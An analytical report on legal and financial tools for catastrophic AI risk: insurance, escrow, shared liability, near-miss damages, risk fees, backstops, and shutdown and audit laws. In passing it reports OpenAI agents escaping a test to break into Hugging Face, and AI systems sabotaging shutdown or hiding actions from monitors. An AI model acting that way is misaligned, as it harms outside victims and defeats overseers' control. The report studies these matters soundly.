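An insurance premium turns an uncertain future loss into a definite cost in this year's budget. Suppose a developer has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and a precaution costing $25 million a year would remove 80% of that risk. If the developer has only its own $10 billion at stake, the precaution would save it an expected $16 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs, so it doesn't take it. Now suppose the law requires the developer to buy a policy that pays the first $20 billion of damages. A premium that just covers expected claims would be $40 million a year, and the precaution would cut it to $8 million. The developer would save $32 million in premiums on top of the $16 million, so the precaution becomes worthwhile.

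The extra saving disappears if the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, because the premium is then the same either way. For smaller disasters, such a policy weakens the developer's incentive to take the precaution. If the accident would cost $15 billion, an uninsured developer would lose its whole $10 billion, but an insured one would lose nothing.

Trout's plan for AI combines compulsory insurance with a special liability rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The definition might depend on the money lost, the type of technical failure, the use of certain weapons or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer alone would be liable, even without proof that it was careless, up to a cap that keeps premiums affordable. Making one company liable reduces litigation and stops one disaster from leading to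 claims against several of an insurer's customers, so insurers can offer that company more cover.

Setting the cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers more careful, although Trout expects it only to reduce the amount of AI development. In the earlier model of yearly spending, raising the amount at stake from $200 billion to $1 trillion increases spending on care from $92 million to $124 million. The stronger argument for a cap is that nobody will sell unlimited insurance.

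Insurance could also correct developers' overconfidence. Trout suggests that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. An insurer with its own money at risk makes a separate estimate of the danger, and the developer's premium reflects that estimate.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout's later article, examines when insurers prevent more harm than their cover encourages. It finds that this approach is most promising for rare, large accidents that hurt strangers, since customers already punish companies for small product failures. But it warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If many companies had to carry about $100 million of cover for every kind of AI harm, insurers would compete on price, wait for claims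 data and exclude catastrophes where they could. The largest technology companies would insure themselves through captive insurers.

The article instead proposes requiring a few frontier developers to each carry at least $2 billion in insurance for named catastrophes, with no exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for biological and chemical weapons. Captive insurers and insurers with weak credit ratings would not qualify.

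Insurers probably wouldn't sell this cover willingly. They told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. At those rates a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but Trout expects the market to fail well before that, somewhere above $500 million. He therefore proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, with the government threatening to force insurance companies into a joint pool if they don't. Developers could lend the mutual their engineers, and each would have a reason to object to a reckless member. However, a mutual with five or six members can't spread risk widely, and $2 billion would cover only 2% of the losses from a $100 billion catastrophe.

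Insurers' record with rare disasters is mixed. A 1981 study cited in the article inferred from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But American insurers were including terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge before the September 2001 attacks, which cost them $32.5 billion. The article concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought about but fail badly with those they haven't.

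### The experience of cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that governments have already tried this approach on computer security and that it failed. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to find ways to expand cyber insurance. It hoped insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and give discounts to companies that installed them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

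The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers mostly didn't offer the expected discounts for better security. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but not that it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based prices on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same premium as before.

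Better data might have helped, but many attacks went unreported and attackers kept changing their methods. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident records, because victims' lawyers could obtain them and use them against the policyholder. Insurers also asked the government for a guarantee against attacks that hit many customers at once. When they didn't get a clear one, many excluded state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, Congress passed a law that would have the government collect incident reports itself.

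Others read the same history more favourably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that cyber insurers paid only 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, despite two worldwide attacks. These replies miss part of the criticism. An insurer can collect enough premiums to cover its total claims without knowing which customers are careless, but a developer's incentive depends on the price of its own policy.

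The article concedes that insurers will struggle to price the risk of each developer's technology. Its best reply is that a premium based on size still makes running more AI more expensive. In the example above, a premium that rose with computing power wouldn't persuade the developer to buy the $25 million precaution, but might persuade it to train fewer models. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard. To do this, they only need to know that the safeguard works and check that the company has it.

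Checking what operators actually do may be the hardest part. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how they govern them or whether the controls they claim to have exist. Monitoring could solve this for routine work. In a simulation in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, an insurer that could read the log of an AI agent's actions and knew what the customer had at stake reduced its average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. But the method needs many comparable records, so it works only for an agent with a fixed job and limited permissions. According to the paper, an unrestricted general-purpose agent is uninsurable on its own. A frontier training run is even less routine, so a compulsory premium would at first be based roughly on size rather than on measured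 risk.

### Bonds and escrow

A government can avoid estimating the risk by making the operator deposit money beforehand. The money goes to victims if there is a disaster, and otherwise the operator gets it back with interest. A third party can hold the deposit in escrow, or a bank can promise the money for a fee. Small Texas oil producers cut their pollution when the state required bonds of this kind.

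The deposit strengthens the incentive only if it adds to what the operator could lose. If an operator with $10 billion raises another $5 billion from investors for the deposit, its threshold for the same $50 million halt as before falls from 0.625% to 0.42%. If it takes the $5 billion from its existing $10 billion instead, the threshold stays at 0.625%, although its lenders can no longer claim that money and the operator can't pay it out as dividends.

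That protection matters most for a heavily indebted cloud provider, whose lenders might leave victims nothing in a bankruptcy. A $500 million deposit that lenders can't claim would lead the provider to halt at a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, and a $5 billion deposit would lower that threshold to 1.25%. Both thresholds are far above the 0.06% at which the public would want it to halt to prevent a $100 billion catastrophe.

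The main objection is the cost of tying up capital. If investors want a 9% return and the escrow account earns 4%, a $5 billion deposit costs $250 million a year. A large developer could afford this, but a new competitor might not be able to. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that requiring a company to hold assets it can't spend may push it closer to bankruptcy, and companies in financial trouble tend to neglect safety. Starting with a small deposit and increasing it with each larger model would ease the problem, but less money would be available to pay for losses caused by the early models.

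Economists disagree about whether deposits or insurance work better. According to the same article, asset requirements may be preferable when a company mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls the severity. A pause before deployment affects the probability, while a fast shutdown switch mostly limits the severity, so it is unclear which approach is better for an operator that needs both measures.

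The government must also decide when to return the deposit. A system with a 1% yearly chance of disaster has a 95% chance of going five years without one, so that record is weak evidence of safety. Thieves could use a stolen model long after the developer has its deposit back.

A deposit can do more to prevent disasters if the operator loses it for breaking a rule, whether or not any harm follows. Suppose halting a run costs a developer $50 million, and the developer forfeits a $1 billion deposit if it fails to halt after a confirmed alarm. Halting is cheaper than risking the deposit if an inspector has more than a 5% chance of catching the violation. Neither the developer nor the inspector has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but someone has to write the rule and inspect the developer.

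With a catastrophe bond, investors put up money, say $5 billion, which they lose if a defined disaster happens, and the developer pays them interest for taking the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes these bonds to cover losses that ordinary insurance can't and to push developers towards tougher safety standards. If investors put the yearly risk at 2%, they will want at least $100 million a year to cover their expected losses. A developer that convinced them it had halved the risk could save $50 million a year. But investors, like insurers, have to judge the developer's safety, and they know even less about it than insurers do.

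### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states use a similar arrangement for failed insurers, and reactor owners already share the cost of large nuclear accidents.

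Suppose a developer with $10 billion causes a $100 billion catastrophe, and the formula divides the other $90 billion among four rivals.

| Rival | Share of the excess | Payment | Expected cost at a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $36 billion | $36 million |
| B | 30% | $27 billion | $27 million |
| C | 20% | $18 billion | $18 million |
| D | 10% | $9 billion | $9 million |

Victims would be paid in full if the rivals had the money. The developer that caused the disaster would still lose only its own $10 billion, so its threshold for halting wouldn't directly change. The additional safety has to come from pressure by the other four, who now face $90 million in expected losses from its conduct.

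They would have to cooperate to apply that pressure. If inspecting the developer cost $50 million and removed 80% of the risk, the four together would save $72 million. But Rival A, the largest, would save only $29 million, so none of them would pay for the inspection alone. Friedman expects developers to agree on shared audits, minimum safety practices and free exchange of alignment tools, which are used to detect and prevent dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Competition law allows some of this cooperation, and the statute could include an explicit exemption.

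Under an exemption, competitors who meet to discuss safety could also agree to raise prices or to demand standards that keep new companies out. And because all developers pay if a court finds one of them liable, the companies that know most about a failure would have a reason to help the defendant deny it. A regulator could reduce both risks by attending the meetings and protecting witnesses, but this would bring back some of the bureaucracy that the plan is supposed to avoid.

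The formula could also penalize careful companies, because computing power and revenue measure size better than carelessness. If Rival A spent $100 million on better containment, its share would still be 40%, and it would still owe $36 billion for a disaster caused by a smaller, more reckless company. Friedman wants the formula to give safer developers a smaller share, much as American bank regulators charge safer banks less for deposit insurance. That would require audits good enough to compare developers' safety, which insurers also lack.

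Sharing liability might make each developer less careful with its own systems. Friedman's simplest remedy is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has spent everything it has. This could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its technology. Friedman therefore considers having rivals pay sooner, as a loan that the responsible developer must repay. Friedman also argues that any remaining recklessness would give rivals more reason to monitor one another. That seems optimistic, because they would need to see inside one another's most secret projects.

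The proposal also depends on ordinary liability rules. If victims can't prove their case against the first developer, there is no excess for anyone to share. And it can't cover losses larger than the industry's combined wealth. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system does limited damage in a way that could easily have been much worse, courts should award punitive damages for the larger risk on top of the usual compensation. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains in a commentary that no court could enforce a judgment after an uninsurable catastrophe, so smaller cases are the only chance to make the developer pay for the risk.

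Suppose an AI system causes a $10 million accident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. The additional award is

$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million,

so the developer owes $110 million in all. (If it could have paid the first $10 billion of the catastrophe itself, the part that victims couldn't collect is $990 billion and the additional award is $99 million.) Over many such accidents, these awards would add up to the expected cost of the catastrophes, even though no single developer could pay for one.

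The additional award can greatly increase the developer's incentive to prevent the accident. If the accident has a 10% chance of happening each year and a $3 million precaution would halve that chance, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $500,000 under ordinary damages. With the additional award, the reduction would be $5.5 million, which is more than the precaution costs, so the developer would take it.

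The sum is correct only if victims win every time. If they win only half of these cases, the additional award must be about $200 million to have the same effect. The award can also be much larger. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagines an accident that had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. If each life is valued at $14.2 million and extinction at $543.5 trillion, the additional award would be about $2 billion.

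The court has to estimate a probability that can't be calculated from statistics. Weil expects each side to call experts and the jury to decide between them, as juries already do when they set damages for pain. Jurors would ask what risk the developer should have foreseen when it deployed the system, and how the system failed would be evidence of that risk. Weil argues that juries don't need to be precise as long as they aren't biased, because a developer plans around the average award.

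That argument is weaker for very small probabilities. Suppose the correct probability is 1 in 10,000, but half of all juries estimate it ten times too high, at 1 in 1,000, and the other half ten times too low, at 1 in 100,000. Their awards would be $1 billion and $10 million, an average of $505 million, or about five times the correct $100 million. A developer facing awards like these might pause too readily, or it might hire better lawyers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) raises four objections to Weil's plan: developers might respond by hiring better lawyers, the plan would need a large change in tort law, accidents related to uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and courts would estimate that relationship inconsistently.

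Existing law is an obstacle. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits the ratio of punitive to ordinary damages. The ratio in the example is ten to one. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

Developers might also respond by preventing embarrassing accidents without making catastrophes less likely. A reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and proposes that courts consider how far preventing the small accident would also have prevented the large one. Filtering out rude chatbot replies, for example, does nothing to stop an agent from escaping, so a lawsuit over rudeness should carry no additional award. The case for an additional award is much stronger when an agent gets out of a test environment and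 damages one company's servers.

Developers would be more tempted to hide small accidents, because hiding one would save $110 million instead of $10 million. Outside victims usually know that they have been harmed but may not know by whom, and the Australian government learned of OpenAI's June intrusion only after twelve weeks. A penalty for concealment could remove the temptation. If a hidden accident has a 40% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to be at least $165 million on top of the $110 million award. Schwarcz and Wolff observe that companies already have every reason to hide their failures, which suggests that any near-miss rule should come with compulsory reporting.

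In a post for LawAI, Weil accepts that liability handles uninsurable risks badly if small accidents are unlikely to come first. For example, if an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no near miss to punish. According to Harvard College (2026), by February 2026 Weil was presenting punitive damages as one part of a package, along with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

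### "Apocalypse insurance"

A government could charge operators directly for the risk they create, without waiting for any accident. This is sometimes called "apocalypse insurance", although the worst disasters would leave nobody to make a claim. The charge matters because it gives operators a reason to reduce the risk beforehand.

Trout has worked out a version for AI developers. Anyone training a model above a set amount of computing power would have to buy a government indemnity and pay a fee for each training run. If experts put the chance that a run leads to a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $1 billion. If a new safeguard lowered their estimate to 0.02%, the fee would fall to $200 million, so developers would have reason to spend up to $800 million on the safeguard. The fee doesn't depend on the developer's assets, which makes this the most complete answer to the judgment-proof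 problem. But the developer must still be able to pay the fee for each run. If extinction is valued as a loss of $543.5 trillion, a 0.1% risk of it would mean a fee of $543.5 billion, which amounts to a ban.

The estimates would come from a regular survey of independent experts and the developers themselves. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents say a risk is above 1%, but on average they predicted that only 15% would. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, while the opposite answer scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so answering honestly gives them the best chance of a high score, as long as they believe most others are honest too.

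Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout would leave each developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee, make independent experts the great majority of respondents, fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. These steps address dishonesty better than error. The method cannot check answers against real catastrophes, so it pays experts for a wrong answer if most of them share it.

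American nuclear operators once paid the government indemnity fees based on a plant's maximum power output. Trout objects that these fees rewarded operators only for building smaller plants. The fee Trout proposes would be based on effective computing power, so it would have much the same fault unless the survey also covers the safeguards each developer uses.

Some of the fees would go back into safety research through quadratic financing, in which the government adds more money to projects that several developers support. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, including $12 million of public money, but if one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, though developers could exploit it by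 trading contributions to one another's projects.

The state fee and near-miss damages require similar estimates, but at different times. A jury setting near-miss damages can study a real failure, while the survey used to set the fee can cover dangers that may never cause one. Trout thinks the fee would send developers a clearer signal with less litigation, which seems right if the survey is reliable. Trout accepts that both the truth serum and quadratic financing need more testing.

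### Public backstops

Governments often pay for disasters even when they haven't promised to, because they can't easily refuse to help victims or let an essential industry collapse. Companies know this, and economists call the resulting carelessness charity hazard. A formal backstop at least lets the government set conditions in advance.

Trout and colleagues favour a scheme like the American nuclear one, in which insurers and the industry pay first and the government covers the excess. They argue that a firm government promise to do so would prevent insurers from withdrawing suddenly after a disaster. In return, the government could demand better security, more openness or contributions to a fund for dealing with disruption caused by AI. The nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit, though it has never faced a large disaster.

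A government backstop needn't weaken the operator's incentives if it pays only the victims. An operator with $10 billion in assets can't pay the other $90 billion of a $100 billion loss, so it gains little if taxpayers cover that part. Rescuing the company does weaken its incentives. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the operator its $10 billion and another $5 billion in future business, so it halts once the chance of catastrophe reaches 0.42%. If the government would pay all damages above $2 billion and save half of the future business, the operator would have only $4.5 billion to lose and wouldn't halt until the chance reached 1.4%. TEPCO's shareholders kept their shares after Fukushima, but a law for AI could state beforehand that shareholders will lose theirs in a rescue.

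Governments also tend to charge too little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the American terrorism insurance programme, which shares insurers' largest losses, collects money only after an attack and at an essentially flat rate. The article cites evidence that American insurers became less careful than those in comparable countries. But more businesses bought terrorism insurance, which was one of the programme's aims.

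Tran objects that state-backed compensation lets AI companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses, and that countries might compete for those companies by offering looser rules. According to Tran, few scholars support schemes paid for entirely by the state unless the government helped create the risk or benefits directly from it. Trout recommends an expiry date, which would give legislators a regular chance to move more of the cost back to the industry. Developers would presumably lobby to renew the scheme on the old terms.

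### The tools compared

| Tool | When the operator pays | Cover above its own assets | Information needed | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Every year | Up to the policy limit | Each operator's risk and precautions | Premiums may reflect size more than care |
| Bond or escrow | Before operating; returned if nothing goes wrong | Only if the deposit is new money | Whether a disaster or breach of the rules occurred | Ties up capital and is small beside the worst losses |
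| Shared residual liability | After a disaster, once its own money runs out; rivals pay the rest | Up to the industry's combined wealth | Who caused the disaster and how risky each rival is | Collusion, and large bills for careful rivals |
| Near-miss damages | After a smaller accident | No fixed limit, if the award is affordable | The chance that the accident could have become a catastrophe | Useless without warning accidents, and rewards hiding them |
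| State fee for risk | Before each training run | No fixed limit, if the fee is affordable | The probability and cost of disasters that have never happened | Experts may share the same mistake |
| Public backstop | Beforehand if the state charges a fee, otherwise possibly never | As much as taxpayers will fund | The cost of the damage, and the risk if the state charges for it | Rescues make operators less careful |

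## Liability beside direct safety rules

Insurance, deposits and near-miss damages mostly let the operator decide whether to halt and change only what each choice costs. A safety rule takes away part of that decision by requiring a particular precaution in advance and penalising the operator for leaving it out, even if no harm follows. Most dangerous industries face both liability and safety rules, and economists have long asked which is better suited to which dangers.

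### Four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983, published 1984) compared liability with direct safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run. Shavell concluded that existing law broadly makes sense in using liability for typical accidents and direct rules for many of the larger hazards to health and the environment.

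For AI, the difference in knowledge between developers and governments mostly favours liability over detailed rules. The developer sees the alerts and knows what its model can do, and an official writing a detailed rule would have to learn much of this from the developer. But a government may know more about some dangers, such as which foreign hackers are trying to steal models.

Direct safety rules have an advantage over liability when an operator could cause more harm than it can pay for. The operator can't pay more in damages than its collectable assets, however large the harm, but a rule works as long as the operator can afford the precaution and the fine.

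The chance of a lawsuit depends partly on whether victims know they were harmed and how much they lost. Shavell points out that liability makes good use of what victims know, and that regulation may work better when the state has to look for the harm. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but the Australian government learned of the June intrusion only when OpenAI told it. Victims may also not sue over small losses. If a break-in costs a company $2 million to repair and a lawsuit would cost $3 million, the company won't sue, even if the developer could have prevented the break-in for $20,000.

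Administrative costs matter little in choosing between liability and direct safety rules. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, but these costs arise only after an accident, while inspectors must be paid every year. Suppose the AI industry has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, after which victims would collect $10 billion. At a dollar per dollar received, litigation would cost an average of $50 million a year, the same as auditing five developers at $10 million each. Either cost is a tenth of the $500 million in expected yearly harm.

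The conflict between knowledge and ability to pay is sharpest for the largest disasters.

### Why use both

Shavell (1983) modeled this conflict formally in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how the danger varies across the industry and must set one standard of care for everyone. The best single standard suits the average company, so it demands too much of safer companies and too little of more dangerous ones. Liability leads each company to take care according to the danger it poses, but the incentive is weak if the company might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay for the harm.

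The report's earlier formula for yearly spending shows how this works with two developers. A catastrophe would cost $20 billion at one and $180 billion at the other. Ideally the safer developer would spend $46 million a year on care and the more dangerous one $90 million. A regulator that can't tell them apart would require $78 million from each. The table adds up care and expected harm for both developers, and the lowest possible total is $176 million a year.

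| Method | Each developer has $10 billion and always loses in court | Each developer can pay in full but loses only 70% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $464 million | $179 million |
| One standard of care for both | $196 million | $196 million |
| Liability plus the best standard | $196 million | $177 million |

With only $10 billion to lose, each developer would spend $32 million under liability alone, so liability adds nothing once the $78 million standard applies. If the developers can pay in full, liability alone works better than the single standard, and combining them is slightly better still. The regulator can then lower the standard to $46 million, because the more dangerous developer will spend $83 million anyway.

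Shavell's general result follows the same pattern. Rules alone are enough when liability gives very little incentive, liability alone is best when injurers always pay in full, and the two work best together in cases between these two. Shavell assumes that the regulator knows the average danger and that every company obeys the standard, which is optimistic for AI.

In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies don't. If the companies underestimate the danger, they take too little care even under full liability, and a higher standard can correct this. That may matter for AI if, as Trout suspects, the most successful developers are also the most overconfident.

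### Three rules that bear on halting

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Illinois has already passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires independent audits. Both measures also include incident reporting.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
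|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability (federal bill) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop and that others can use | The ability to stop a system, suspend accounts and cut off users | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A yearly outside audit of compliance with the act's safety-framework and disclosure duties | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each |
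| Incident report (federal bill) | As for shutdown capability | A report to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days | $2 million a day |
| Incident report (Illinois) | Any developer of a model above the same computing limit | A report to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 if lives are in imminent danger | As for audits, but only for developers above the revenue limit |

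Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the federal bill on 23 July 2026. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page listed it as in committee. In September, Benedetto and Lewis (2026) mentioned another July bill, the bipartisan Frontier Act, which would require independent evaluation and incident reports.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July. The state is the first to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's other duties are close to those in California and New York, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), so neither it nor the federal bill binds any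 operator in 2026.

The federal bill would require Homeland Security to consider milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps would do less harm to other people than a shutdown would.

The department could also order a company to act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes a power to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower, because the department must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. These incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. Some of these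 could happen before anyone was hurt, but a warning from worried staff would not be enough for the department to issue an order. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", which could be a serious gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the break-in didn't count. The department could reply that the testing ended when the agents got out.

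A fine of $20 million a day would make it worthwhile for the company to obey some shutdown orders but not others. Defying an order for a two-week pause could bring $280 million in fines, far more than the $50 million the pause costs in the main example. But a company earning $30 billion a year from a model takes in about $82 million a day, so it might prefer paying the fine to withdrawing the model. The bill would let the attorney general go to court in such a case.

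In September, OpenAI already had a way to stop its run but took hours to use it. Requiring a switch would have made little difference unless the department's rules also set a deadline for using it.

The Illinois audit could catch this kind of failure if the developer had promised a fast response. From 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor checks that they follow it and examines their internal controls, but the act lets developers set their own risk thresholds. A developer risks a fine for breaking a thirty-minute pause rule only if it put that rule in its framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result.

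Illinois's definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. It covers loss of control if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model if it undermines the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. No injuries have been reported from the September run or the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI might not have had to report either incident.

### How a rule changes a lawsuit

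A broken safety rule can help a victim prove negligence. Many American courts treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident, and others treat it as evidence of negligence. The Illinois act doesn't let victims sue merely because a developer broke it, but it preserves their existing legal rights. A victim could therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim and show the jury that the developer had ignored its own framework. The federal bill has no clause on damages suits.

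Compliance with safety rules usually helps an operator's defence but doesn't decide the case, because a statute may set only a minimum standard. The AI LEAD Act would follow this approach, while Illinois's SB 3444 would make compliance much closer to a full defence.

The effect on halting depends on whether the rule covers the decision to halt. The example is again an operator with $10 billion that could cause a $100 billion catastrophe and could remove 80% of the risk with a $50 million halt. The probabilities of losing in court are invented.

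| Rule | Chance of losing if it halts | Chance of losing if it carries on | Threshold for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 1.25% |
| Requires a halt; a breach is strong evidence of negligence | 50% | 90% | 0.63% |
| The same, and compliance is a full defence | 0% | 90% | 0.56% |
| Doesn't cover halting; compliance is a partial defence | 25% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Doesn't cover halting; compliance is a full defence | 0% | 0% | Damages give no reason to halt |

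A compliance defence gives operators more reason to take the precautions a rule requires, but less reason to take any others. That may be acceptable for a mature technology whose useful precautions are well known, but it is a poor fit for frontier AI because developers are still discovering which precautions work.

Audits can also make it cheaper to prove a case. An Illinois auditor must describe any material departure from the act's requirements, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The state can't release its unredacted copies under its public-records law, but a victim who sues could ask the court to order disclosure. In the earlier example, if the report cut the cost of a lawsuit from $3 million to $1 million, the company would sue over its $2 million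 loss, and the developer would have a reason to spend the $20,000. An audit that found no material departures would help the developer instead, even if the developer's framework was too weak.

### Dean Ball's case against relying on courts

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the technology policy writer Dean Ball argues that judges, juries and legal scholars built America's strict product liability system with almost no votes by legislatures or the public. He expects any limits on AI liability to erode, as earlier liability limits did. He complains of "casino dynamics", in which a lucky few win large settlements, and warns that tort suits could end the rapid growth of software, which has long relied on contracts that disclaim liability. He lists vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone masts as other innovations that had legal protection.

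For business customers, Ball sketches a scheme in which AI systems would negotiate contracts. A developer might offer generous compensation to a florist and much less to a hospital, where mistakes cost more. Companies that joined the scheme would get a shield against tort claims.

Ball says this system wouldn't suit catastrophes, but he doesn't think liability alone does much to prevent them either. The possible losses are so extreme that managers tend to disregard them, and nobody has good quantitative models of the risk. He suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards in return for limits on liability.

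A reader's comment on the essay raises the main difficulty, which is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger who never signed a contract. Ball says contracts could provide for outsiders, but outsiders would have no part in negotiating them. Rocket launches are also a doubtful example of protection from liability, since American launch companies must insure against harm to outsiders and remain liable for very large losses.

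Weil responds to concerns about unpredictable juries by arguing that developers respond to the average award. This holds for a company facing many claims, but not for one facing a single catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Courts have also been slow to punish new technology. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that makers of self-driving cars escaped liability in most American cases, and that in August 2025 a jury for the first time held one liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. That record does little to support fears of frequent verdicts against developers, but it suggests that victims can't rely on the courts.

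Ball is right that liability alone is weak against catastrophes, and Shavell's ability-to-pay test leads to the same conclusion. That weakness is a reason to add rules, but it doesn't justify giving up liability in exchange for them. If meeting industry standards protected a developer from lawsuits, liability would give it no reason to act on a danger the standards had missed.

### Silence about known dangers

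Under negligence, a written warning can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Suppose staff think there is a 1% chance of catastrophe and the operator carries on anyway. If nobody recorded the warning, the operator has a 50% chance of losing in court and expects to pay $50 million in damages. If someone recorded it, the chance of losing rises to 80%.

| Choice | Cost of halting | Expected damages | Total cost to the operator | Expected harm to everyone |
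|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record, carry on | $0 | $50 million | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Record, carry on | $0 | $80 million | $80 million | $1 billion |
| Record, halt | $50 million | $10 million | $60 million | $200 million |

Once a record exists, the operator is better off halting. But it is even better off if nobody makes the record, because that saves it $10 million, while adding $800 million to expected harm. Strict liability reduces the incentive to avoid making a record because the victim doesn't have to show what the operator knew, although the operator can still gain by hiding evidence that its system caused the damage.

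If concealment has a 40% chance of discovery, as assumed earlier, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million to remove this gain. Illinois limits the penalty for a first violation to $1 million. It does require large developers to report to the state, normally every three months, by summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a warning that never reached a formal assessment could still go unreported.

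Employees may report dangers even when their company would rather they didn't. The Illinois act bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. The protection covers people who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and others must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It might have helped a member of OpenAI's team who wanted to report a danger in May, but it wouldn't have made the team report one.

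Haykel describes a different approach that offers companies immunity from liability in return for audits and disclosure. In principle, a company that can't be sued over what it reveals has less reason to hide it. Neither Illinois nor the federal bill goes that far. Both keep some reports from the public, and the federal bill would also make voluntary disclosure of a violation a factor in setting the fine.

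Protecting a report from use in court would make the operator more willing to file it but less likely to halt the system. In the example, continuing to run the system after a protected report would cost the operator $50 million, the same as staying silent, so it would report the danger and keep running the system. Someone else would then have to stop the system, but the Illinois act gives its agency no power to order a halt, and Homeland Security could use its proposed power only after a covered incident.

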